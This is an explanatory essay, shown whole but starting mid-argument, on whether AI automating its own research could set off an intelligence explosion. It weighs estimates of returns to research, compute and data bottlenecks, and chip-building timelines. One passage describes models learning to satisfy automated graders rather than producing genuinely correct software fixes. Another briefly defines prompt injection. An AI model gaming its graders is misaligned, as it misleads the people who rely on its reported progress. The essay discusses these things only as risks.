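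Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which makes the outer exponent 1/0.39, or 2.56. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour multiplies research by 2^2.56, or about 5.9. If it can do 90% of them, the figure is 10^2.56, or about 370. The full formula also gives the result for smaller amounts of AI labour:

| AI researchers per human researcher | Research output if AI can do 50% of tasks | Output if AI can do 90% |
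|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3× | 11× |
| 100 | 5.5× | 68× |
| 1,000 | 5.8× | 210× |
| No limit | 5.9× | 370× |

When AI can do half the tasks in AI research, going from 10 AI researchers per human researcher to 1,000 adds little, because progress is limited by how quickly people can do the other half. Economists call this a Baumol effect, and it is why efficiency alone can't sustain an explosion in AI progress.

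Greater AI capability alone can't sustain the pace of AI progress. With 10 AI researchers for each human one, the workforce is 11 times larger than before, so output can't rise more than 11-fold, however many tasks AI learns to do. New abilities spread the same workforce over more tasks. In the standard model, the number of researchers must keep growing because ideas get harder to find, and on a fixed stock of chips, only efficiency gains can make it grow.

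The ceilings depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for AI research. Tadepalli took 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, and considered values from 0 to 0.83. If σ is 0, the ceiling is 2-fold when half the tasks are automated and 10-fold when 90% are. If σ is 0.83, those ceilings rise to about 59-fold and 760,000-fold.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Each part of the model has its own version of r. Each time cumulative research doubles, efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1, and the lower one determines how strongly it accelerates.

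This can happen without AI ever doing every task. In the model, the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If it shrinks quickly enough, the limit these tasks impose rises ahead of the growing AI workforce and never holds it back for long.

Efficiency corresponds to running more copies of an AI or running them faster. Capability could come from training on examples of new tasks or from better reasoning. Because the model treats both sources the same way, it can show that AI needs to take on new tasks at a certain pace, but not which source would make that possible.

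### Putting numbers on the two conditions

To estimate efficiency returns, Tadepalli compares efficiency, which he has growing about 2.5-fold a year, with the research staff of leading labs, which has grown about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86:

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The result of 1.07 is barely above the threshold, and it depends on how he combined four very different estimates of efficiency. He gave half the weight to the fall in compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a difficult science exam, which alone would give 1.36. The rest went to estimates based on training. Other figures for software progress change the result much more. The 1.57-fold annual gain in the experiment on Patel's website gives 0.52, and Ho's guess of 10-fold gives 2.7. Both figures concern training, so neither is an exact replacement, but the wide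 range they produce shows that 1.07 is not a figure to rely on heavily.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Then he fits a curve to the lengths of METR's tasks to find how much of the work is in tasks longer than any given length. By this curve, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people had to do half of all the work, one doubling would cut their share to 20%, and another to 8%.

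The horizons of leading models have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Some of that growth came from larger training runs, which would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed, so Tadepalli credits only 46% of it to software. That implies a doubling about every 285 days from software alone. The calculation is

capability returns = (k × s × h) / ((1−σ) × g)

= (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

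Here k describes the curve of task lengths, s is the share credited to software, h is the growth rate of the horizon, and g is the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli reports 3.45, using less rounded inputs.

This looks well above 1, but much of the margin depends on two uncertain inputs. If σ is zero, capability returns fall to about 1.35. If k takes the lowest value that Tadepalli considers, 0.52, they fall to about 1.37. With both changes, they fall to 0.53. The evidence for k is thin, since only 15 of the tasks used to estimate it took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5.

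The larger weakness of METR's time horizons is that they use a task's length to measure its difficulty. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. Choosing which research direction to pursue might take a good scientist an afternoon, yet a model that can complete 12-hour software tasks may still choose badly. If tasks like this are an important part of AI research, the trend in time horizons overstates how quickly AI is taking over that research.

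Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. The capability and efficiency conditions both held in 49% of them, which made an explosion possible in the model. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose and the data come from a period when people did most of the research.

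A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. An explosion happened in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Tadepalli concludes that a government wanting to prevent an explosion should target efficiency first. In his central case, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough to prevent one.

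### What the model leaves out

Tadepalli only partly solves the problem of the first-year students. Once AI can do a task, the model treats doing it better and doing it with fewer resources as the same thing. An AI system that chose research directions far better than any person would count only as a more efficient worker on that task, so many mediocre choices could still substitute for one brilliant choice. The model therefore doesn't cover an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which is close to what Good had in mind.

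If AI could do every task, the ceiling would also disappear, because there would be no human work left to wait for. The outcome would then depend only on the efficiency condition, as in the standard model. Some forecasters expect AI research to get close to that point within a few years, in which case the estimate of 1.07 would matter even more and the estimate of 3.45 would hardly matter.

The model leaves out generation time, the time each round of research and training takes. When both conditions hold, technology becomes infinite within a finite time, which Ord's argument rules out unless the rounds can shrink towards nothing. The model also uses compute only to run AI researchers, but those researchers would need chips to test their ideas too. Tadepalli calls this missing experiment compute potentially one of the biggest obstacles to an explosion.

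## Whether scarce compute would hold back a takeoff

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion concerns the experiment compute that the standard model leaves out:

1. Developers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change will improve a model, so better AI needs experiments.
2. Experiments need compute.
3. The stock of chips grows slowly, and in a software intelligence explosion it doesn't grow at all.
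4. More AI researchers, or smarter ones, would therefore soon be waiting for machines.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, including training that did not feed directly into a released model, and only 10% went to final training runs. Better planning could get more out of the same chips for a while. But ideas would keep getting harder to find, so progress would slow once the experiments were as efficient as possible.

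### A ceiling on research output

Economists would express the objection with a formula much like Tadepalli's, but with experiment compute in place of the tasks that only people can do:

R = [½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research output, E is experiment compute and L is research labour, and all three equal 1 today. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 2/3, then ρ is −½, and the formula becomes

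R = 1 / (½ × E^(−½) + ½ × L^(−½))²

If E stays at 1 while labour grows, the labour term shrinks towards zero, which leaves 1/(½)², or 4. So even unlimited labour can't make research more than four times as fast.

For any elasticity below 1, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)). When the elasticity is above 1, ρ is positive, so the labour term grows with L instead of shrinking and there is no ceiling. (Tadepalli weights the inputs differently, so the same elasticity gives a different ceiling in that model.)

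| Increase in research labour | Output if σ = 2/3 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 3.3× | 10× | 30× |
| 10,000× | 3.9× | 100× | 2,550× |
| 1,000,000× | 4.0× | 1,000× | 250,000× |
| No limit | 4× | No limit | No limit |

Elasticities below 1 are common elsewhere in the economy. Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) quotes an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would put the ceiling at about 5. Davidson had heard of economic estimates that imply ceilings from 2 to 100.

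An elasticity of exactly 1 removes the ceiling, but scarce compute can still prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that about two-thirds of a leading lab's research spending goes on compute. If labs spend efficiently, 1% more labour raises research output by only about a third of 1%. With compute fixed, this divides r, the returns to research, by about three. Their central estimates of r for three areas of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9, so the corrected figures run from 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold of 1.

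### Evidence from four AI companies

Only one study has tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used 27 observations, one per company per year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that a company that can easily replace staff with compute will buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity measures how strongly companies respond to that change in relative prices.

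In their first version, the two inputs are staff and raw compute. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, so if wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. Scarce compute would then put no ceiling on progress, and an explosion would depend only on whether r is above 1.

The second version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. It replaces raw compute with the number of such experiments the company can run, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. Negative values make no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

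The results are opposite because the price of compute fell while the price of a full-size experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, which looks like replacing staff with machines. But their largest models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. If the price of compute is measured by the price of such an experiment, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it even as it got more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

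Neither version is convincing. Adding the size of the largest models to the equation changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. The second version depends on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu took the ratio from one press report, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed. It also puts nearly the same figures on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation.

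The first result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold, where a ceiling exists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they later helped to write, calls their findings inconclusive.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They think the effect of scarce compute depends on whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, better algorithms alone can't solve the problem. An algorithm that doubles efficiency makes each experiment twice as informative, but it also makes the leading model twice as advanced, so a full-size experiment still needs as many chips as before.

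Ho and Whitfill suggest a more direct test, in which a lab gives researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compares how much they discover. No lab has published such an experiment. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, and how much faster with twice the compute.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson doubts that elasticities from manufacturing apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate them from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by many powers of ten. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful. A human firm may take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks.

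The economic estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of having better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a lab would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times, which exceeds the fourfold ceiling, presumably with no extra chips. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but they suggest that better reasoning could overcome a shortage of compute where more copies could not.

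Better researchers could save compute by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early, making the code run faster, or testing ideas on small models to predict results on large ones. A washing-machine factory has few equivalent savings. Davidson therefore finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, which puts the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1.

With an elasticity in that range, the ceiling on research speed matters little at first. If the elasticity is 0.83, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research 6 times as fast, compared with 10 times if it is 1. A 100,000-fold increase makes research 20 times as fast, compared with 316 times. Davidson concludes that scarce compute probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later.

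He also argues that the formula is too pessimistic because it assumes the scarcest input limits all research progress. Labs have several routes to better AI, including better tools around a finished model, and only one of them has to avoid the compute shortage. He puts the chance of an explosion despite limited compute at 10 to 40%. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, with no new hardware.

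Whether scarce compute would hold back a takeoff depends largely on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that small experiments often miss the most valuable ideas. For example, multi-query attention, which saves memory, offered little in tests on small models in 2019 but became important as models grew. Ho's essay for Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A lab that relied on small tests would therefore miss some good ideas and waste large runs on bad ones.

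Davidson replies that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of full-size experiments anyone could run fell sharply. If those experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

Josephson answers that the "small" experiments have grown too. Leading labs now run them on dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, which may be enough to reveal an idea that works only at scale. A lab with a fixed stock of chips could not keep enlarging its experiments. Another weakness in Davidson's argument is that software progress may have kept up its pace only because training runs were growing.

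### If software progress itself needs larger training runs

A separate objection is that even if AI researchers could test every idea with little compute, the best ideas might bring large gains only in training runs that need more compute than a lab has. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so a lab limited to tiny runs would have gained only about 8-fold from it, however many researchers it had.

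Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from the first version of that study to estimate how much slower progress would have been on fixed compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold as training runs grew, doubling every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain comes from the switch to the Transformer.

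Estimates of r rise in proportion to the measured growth in software efficiency. If half of that growth came from larger training runs, the true r for a fixed stock of chips would be half the estimate. Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.6 to 0.95, which is below the threshold.

Davidson accepts the point in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which says that halving r "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". This is a larger concession than any in his earlier note, which dealt mainly with experiments.

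In his essay, Ho weighs the same problem against evidence in the other direction. Older estimates of r assumed that software efficiency grew threefold a year, and Ho's own guess of tenfold would raise them. He thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before studying the question, but he doesn't think the limits on compute rule it out. He gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold software gain within a year. He told a reader of Epoch AI's newsletter that he had both experiment and training compute in mind.

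Ho's 15% is within Davidson's range of 10 to 40%, and they define an explosion in nearly the same way, though they often take opposite sides in this debate. Davidson gave his range before he conceded the point about training compute, so their estimates may now be even closer.

A lab with fixed compute might still make fast progress. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look instead for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Ho is sceptical because people would probably have found such algorithms by now if they were easy to find. Universities have been short of compute for years without overtaking the leading labs, which supports his view, but they have also had far fewer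 researchers than an automated lab would.

Better data is another way to make progress when compute is scarce, because a new RL environment may improve a model without a larger training run. Nobody has established how much these gains depend on scale, but some seem to, because reinforcement learning needs a model that is already good enough to succeed occasionally.

When compute stops growing may matter too. Forethought points out that each increase in scale can make new algorithms worth using, so a lab that starts with far more compute than today's labs have might have many improvements left to find. Past progress at smaller scales would then be a poor guide to how far software could go. This makes an explosion harder to forecast and could make it more likely.

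A lab with a fixed stock of chips could also enlarge its training runs by taking compute from experiments. If final runs use 10% of research compute, they could grow at most tenfold, and only if the lab gave up all its experiments.

### How fast the stock of chips can grow

The stock of chips is growing quickly, though the argument so far has treated it as fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2026 estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. More capable AI also brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Scarce compute would hold back a takeoff less if AI could make this growth much faster, but construction times suggest that it couldn't do so quickly.

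Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long a developer waits for additional compute once it decides to invest. The wait grows with the developer's total investment, because larger orders need new buildings, then new power plants, and eventually new chip plants:

| What the developer needs | Total investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
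| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip plant | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip plant | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait for it. At the growth rate of the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay this to about 2035. Worldwide compute growth shows little sign of slowing so far, though a trend measured over several years could hide a recent slowdown.

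Determined developers can build faster than this. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while one to two years is more typical. Governments could issue permits faster, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Chip plants are harder to speed up because their specialised machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive. An AI system that designed a much better chip would still have to wait for a plant to make it.

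Local opposition can also slow construction. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

If the objection about experiments is right, a sudden supply of unlimited AI labour would cause a burst of progress, after which research output could grow only as fast as the stock of chips. In the formula with an elasticity of 2/3, the ceiling on research output is always four times the available experiment compute. If that compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the ceiling rises from 4 times today's output to 13 times after one year and 44 times after two.

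If r is 1, growth in software efficiency would then settle at 3.3-fold per year, within the range of estimates for recent years. AI would be further ahead after the burst, but its progress would not keep accelerating.

A takeoff driven by hardware alone would take years. At 3.3-fold a year, compute takes about two years to grow tenfold and nearly ten years to grow 100,000-fold. Davidson's definition of an explosion requires that 100,000-fold increase within one year. His 2023 forecast includes a 10,000-fold rise in effective compute. If the largest training runs grew only as fast as the stock of chips, that rise would take almost eight years with no software progress, or about four if software efficiency also tripled every year.

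## Whether scarce data would hold back a takeoff

Data is the other input that could run short. Models learn from text, demonstrations and practice tasks that come mostly from people, who can't supply them much faster just because AI research has sped up. In the September 2026 Forethought analysis where he conceded the point about larger training runs, Davidson concluded that scarce data would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it. He also concluded that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most other work within a year of the explosion.

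He separates three kinds of shortage. A shortage of quantity means too little data of a kind the developer already has, such as encyclopedia articles or coding tasks of a given difficulty. A shortage of quality means the data shows the right skill but not at a high enough standard. A shortage of coverage means a skill is missing from the data altogether. For example, a developer may have thousands of finished financial models in Excel but no record of the steps people took to build them.

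Any of these could cause delays in three phases. Developers first scale up their models until AI matches people at AI research. The software intelligence explosion follows, inside data centres. AI then spreads through the economy and learns thousands of other jobs. Davidson's views, slightly condensed, are:

| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pre-training runs | Already reduces them too | Few examples of skills such as choosing a research direction |
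| Software intelligence explosion | No serious problem | Harder to improve beyond the best human work | New techniques arrive without human explanations |
| Spread through the economy | Small amounts are enough if AI learns as efficiently as people | Messy data is good enough | Each job needs real data, which takes months to collect |

He worries least about the quantity of data during the explosion. Software progress reduces the need for data as well as compute, so it doesn't depend on a growing supply. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment.

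### Teaching AI to do AI research

Davidson dates the start of the explosion to what he calls AI-human parity, when a company's AI systems alone would make research progress as quickly as its human researchers alone. He thinks a lack of data could significantly delay that point, though he gives no figure. Code is plentiful, but few records show how a good researcher chooses a direction or decides to abandon one. If skills learned through reinforcement learning carry over poorly to new tasks, developers may have to build practice tasks for most parts of a researcher's job.

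Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that developers already work this way. He cites Mechanize's account of an engineer who spends a week building an environment to fix one failure in a leading model. People with the right expertise are also scarce. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in what a model reads). He needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire" (quoted in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*).

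A task may also be easy to check but hard to practise. Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task has to be "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it thousands of times from the same starting point. Software can easily confirm that an online order went through, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Patel thinks this partly explains why models have been slow to master ordinary websites. Much of AI research is grindable, since a lab can rerun a small training experiment as often as its chips allow, but choosing a research programme that will succeed in two years is not.

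### Better data than people can supply

So far, developers have improved their data mostly by bringing it closer to the best human work, through filtering, expert demonstrations and practice tasks. Davidson calls the best data they could easily get this way the "human-quality ceiling". His argument that progress will slow there has four steps:

1. Much of the measured progress in software came from better data.
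2. Developers got that data by collecting skill that already existed, in experts' heads or in things people had made.
3. Once AI outperforms the experts, they have little left to teach it.
4. AI must then make better data itself, by thinking at length about each demonstration or by designing harder tasks, and this takes scarce compute.

He doesn't expect progress to stop, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. An expert can set a problem they couldn't solve and still check the solutions, and a model's successful attempts are then better than anything the expert could have written. Lean already makes this possible in mathematics. It is harder in open-ended work, where Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that fault might produce superhuman data and fail to recognise it.

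Davidson's central claim is that passing the ceiling slows progress only once. In an example from Forethought, an intelligence explosion would have taken four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more to reach superintelligence. If each step takes 50% longer, the first takes 6 months and the second takes 1.5. The explosion is slower overall, but the second step is still four times as fast as the first. Davidson sees no reason why losing human experts would slow the second step more, since neither step can draw on them.

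But making good data might get harder as models improve. In the example, this would have to make the second step take more than six times as long as planned before it became slower than the first, though the example assumes very steep acceleration. With Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 for efficiency returns, each doubling of efficiency takes about 96% as long as the last. If the difficulty of making data added just 5% to the length of each successive doubling, progress would no longer accelerate.

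The loss of human experts might also mean that r, the returns to research, is lower than past data suggests. In the experiment on Patel's website, better data accounted for about 65% of the efficiency gain in logarithmic terms. If data improved at half its old pace, software efficiency would grow about a third more slowly. Davidson would count this as a one-time loss of speed. But if past growth drew on a stock of human skill that AI will exhaust, estimates of r are too high, just as they would be if past growth depended on larger training runs. Cutting Ho and Whitfill's range for r by a third would leave about 0.8 to 1.3, which no longer clearly favours an explosion. Their paper *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes measuring data's share of software progress directly, which would help to settle whether r is lower.

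Some evidence supports Davidson's view. In many fields, training data has been approaching the human ceiling for years, and software progress there may not have slowed. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it nears the ceiling, past trends already include the resulting slowdown, and progress beyond the ceiling could even be faster than those trends imply. But developers may have kept up the pace by moving on to fields where they had not yet hired experts.

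### New techniques without textbooks

A model that can work with the Transformer was trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist yet. Davidson calls the resulting burden a "paradigm tax". He expects AI to reach parity with people while still needing far more data than they do to learn something new, and to compensate with speed, numbers and knowledge. It could then match people at using today's techniques but fall behind them again with the techniques it invents. A developer would have to spend time and compute teaching models each new method, or avoid some promising ones.

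An AI could describe its discovery in a paper, but a model wouldn't learn much from one paper. People's understanding of a discovery also grows after it is first published, as physicists now understand general relativity far better than Einstein did in 1917. To teach models a new technique properly, the AI would have to write many varied explanations, worked examples and programs, and models often learn less well from such synthetic text than from human writing.

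Davidson thinks automated researchers could overcome the shortage of data by improving synthetic data, in-context learning or the training algorithm. Once models can master an idea from a small amount of material, this disadvantage disappears. AI might eventually have the advantage, because thousands of copies could practise a month-old technique in parallel and gain more experience with it than any person could have.

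This solution requires AI that learns inefficiently to invent a better way of learning. Patel finds it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn could discover an algorithm that people have sought for most of a century. A reader of the Forethought newsletter raised a related doubt, that an accelerating explosion may be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, because good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field. In that case, scarce data would postpone the start of the explosion, and Davidson's estimate of how much scarce data lengthens the explosion would leave out most of the delay.

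Replying to an essay by Patel (2025), Greenblatt instead predicted that AI would use huge amounts of compute and practice to fully automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning on the job. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company has some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems. The recent gains in learning unfamiliar games support this view a little. But a model can master a small game with fixed rules in one session, while learning a new branch of AI research might take it months.

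### A delay of less than a factor of two

Davidson would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgement, but the experiment on Patel's website allows a rough check. If designs kept improving at their old pace and data stopped improving, software progress would take about 2.9 times as long. For it to take less than twice as long, data would have to improve at roughly a quarter of its old pace or faster. That seems achievable in mathematics and programming, where software can check the work. It is much less certain for research judgement, and the calculation leaves out the resources needed to teach models new techniques.

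Even a twofold delay would cancel the whole speed-up at the start of a takeoff. Davidson estimates that at parity, AI and people together would supply about ten times as much research labour as people alone. With compute contributing half of progress, software would improve about three times as fast (the square root of ten), and AI overall about twice as fast.

The forecast would fail if AI could not judge its own work well enough to make better data, if each new technique were much harder to teach than the last, or if parity itself required human-level sample efficiency. Either of the first two problems could also stop progress from accelerating if r is only slightly above 1. The forecast covers only the explosion, so a long delay in reaching parity would be consistent with it.

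### From digital tasks to physical ones

An AI system emerging from the explosion would be an expert in AI research but would know little about most other jobs. Davidson expects it to learn them quickly because learning algorithms carry over to new domains better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess is no use at Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both games with the same learning algorithm. The Transformer, developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Human brains evolved among hunters on the savanna but can learn string theory. Davidson therefore thinks an algorithm that learns efficiently from digital tasks would probably learn efficiently from physical ones too.

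Developers could test whether a learning algorithm works in new domains before relying on it. They might develop it on code and mathematics, then see whether it could also learn World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. If it couldn't, they would change it and try again. Human brains can do office work even though evolution never selected them for it.

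These examples don't quite show that Davidson's algorithm could carry an ability to learn from little data from one field to another. The Transformer works in many fields, but developers still need a large dataset in each one, so its success is no evidence of such a transfer. AlphaZero learned both games by playing against itself an enormous number of times, with fixed rules and a clear winner. The human brain does learn efficiently in many fields, but evolution shaped it through constant contact with the physical world, and people only later used it for abstract work. Davidson's algorithm would have to transfer from abstract work to the physical world.

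Self-driving cars are a precedent for slow data collection holding back AI progress. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that driving systems followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, because safety and other practical limits restricted how quickly each version could learn from real driving.

Patel describes two ways for AI to get more from scarce experience. In on-policy self-distillation, a model works through a long session, and developers then train the original model to match the predictions of the copy that has the whole session in its input. This puts the lessons into the parameters without automatic scoring, as long as the model learned the right lessons during the session. In the other method, which Patel calls "dreaming", the model builds a simulation of the workplace it has seen and practises there, much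 as EfficientZero rehearses Atari games. He considers dreaming much more speculative, because the world is far harder to simulate than a game.

### Skills that need real problems

Reed thinks no amount of work inside a data centre would produce superintelligence in most fields. He argues that people get good at things by practising, and that for most jobs the web contains only descriptions and advice. For example, it has plenty of articles about raising money for a company but few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. Learning a job from such text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Code is the main exception, because programmers put the work itself online. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help with the other jobs, because a learner that needs a thousandth as much data still needs some.

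Simulated practice would not solve the problem either, because an AI system can't tell whether it is improving at a task it doesn't yet understand. Reed points to SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept. A system that used such scores to improve itself might appear to approach superintelligence while mostly learning to satisfy the graders. Reed calls this a "Goodhart singularity", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

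Some of the information also doesn't exist yet. A company finds out what customers want by offering them something and seeing whether they buy it. Reed takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used it to argue against central planning. An AI planner, however intelligent, can't look up preferences that nobody has revealed.

The same problem applies to the search for a better learning algorithm, because researchers need a wide range of real problems to find out which is best. Reed quotes the AI policy researcher Herbie Bradley, who warns against treating AI labs "as a black box separate from the world". Bradley also suggests that jobs will change as companies adopt AI, so data collected in advance could go out of date.

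Patel agrees that much of this experience has to come from the world. Building a company or winning an election takes months or years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out which speech mattered. But he thinks learning from real work could also drive rapid progress. If AI systems in every kind of job could combine what they learned, one model would in effect learn every job at once. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it could happen without any further improvement in algorithms. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does, in any white-collar job. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that he gave even odds by the end of 2028, because he expected automated research to bring the breakthrough forward.

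Reed's argument is much stronger against superintelligence in every field than against an explosion limited to AI research. A lab that uses AI to train a better model gets a real result, and Reed accepts that AI companies benefit from being their own customers for code. But he told Transformer that AI research also includes running huge computing clusters, co-ordinating dozens of projects and producing chips, and that many small delays could lengthen the takeoff by several years. Chip production matters less for an explosion in software alone. Reed and Davidson could therefore both be right about the explosion and still disagree about whether AI would then take months or many years to master every other field.

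The journalist Timothy Lee made a related argument in his 2023 Understanding AI article *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. A student who has reached the frontier of physics by reading 20 textbooks would learn little from another 180. Lee expected AI to plateau near human level on many tasks for the same reason, even if it learned to get more out of each document. Further progress would need trial and error, as when Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials for the filament of a light bulb. Lee also argued that knowledge of one subject doesn't necessarily help with another. Knowing French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket, so the best AI for designing rockets would probably come from companies that already build them.

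AI has since gone well beyond the human frontier in mathematics without new observations of the world. But a proof needs no physical test, so this success is weak evidence that AI could design rockets or drugs without testing them. Bostrom told Lee that a more intelligent designer could choose designs that tolerate uncertainty, much as Lego bricks click together without careful measurement. A reader of Understanding AI added that engineers build new kinds of skyscraper without first watching prototypes collapse. Lee replied to similar objections that every simulation leaves something out, and only a physical test can show whether the omission matters. Engineers can trust skyscraper simulations because they have long experience with steel and concrete. Better reasoning could therefore replace many tests in a mature field but fewer in a new one, such as nanotechnology.

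### Recording 1,000 people for four months

Davidson thinks people could supply the missing data quickly if they chose to. For each job, 1,000 workers could record their screens and wear head cameras. In four months they would produce about 330 years of experience, or roughly 690,000 working hours at 40 hours a week. That is more than eight 40-year careers. Covering 1,000 jobs would take a million people, a fifth of the number of experts in Mercor's network.

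This would be far too little data to train AI for many jobs with today's methods. Tesla's driving system draws on almost 500 times as many hours of driving. It would be more than enough for a learner as efficient as a person, so the plan works only if the explosion has already produced such a learner.

The recordings would also cover no more than four months at a stretch, so they might show an architect designing a roof but not whether it leaked five years later. Recording more architects wouldn't help. Rare events would be less of a problem, because something that happens to each worker once in a 40-year career would appear about eight times in 330 years of recordings.

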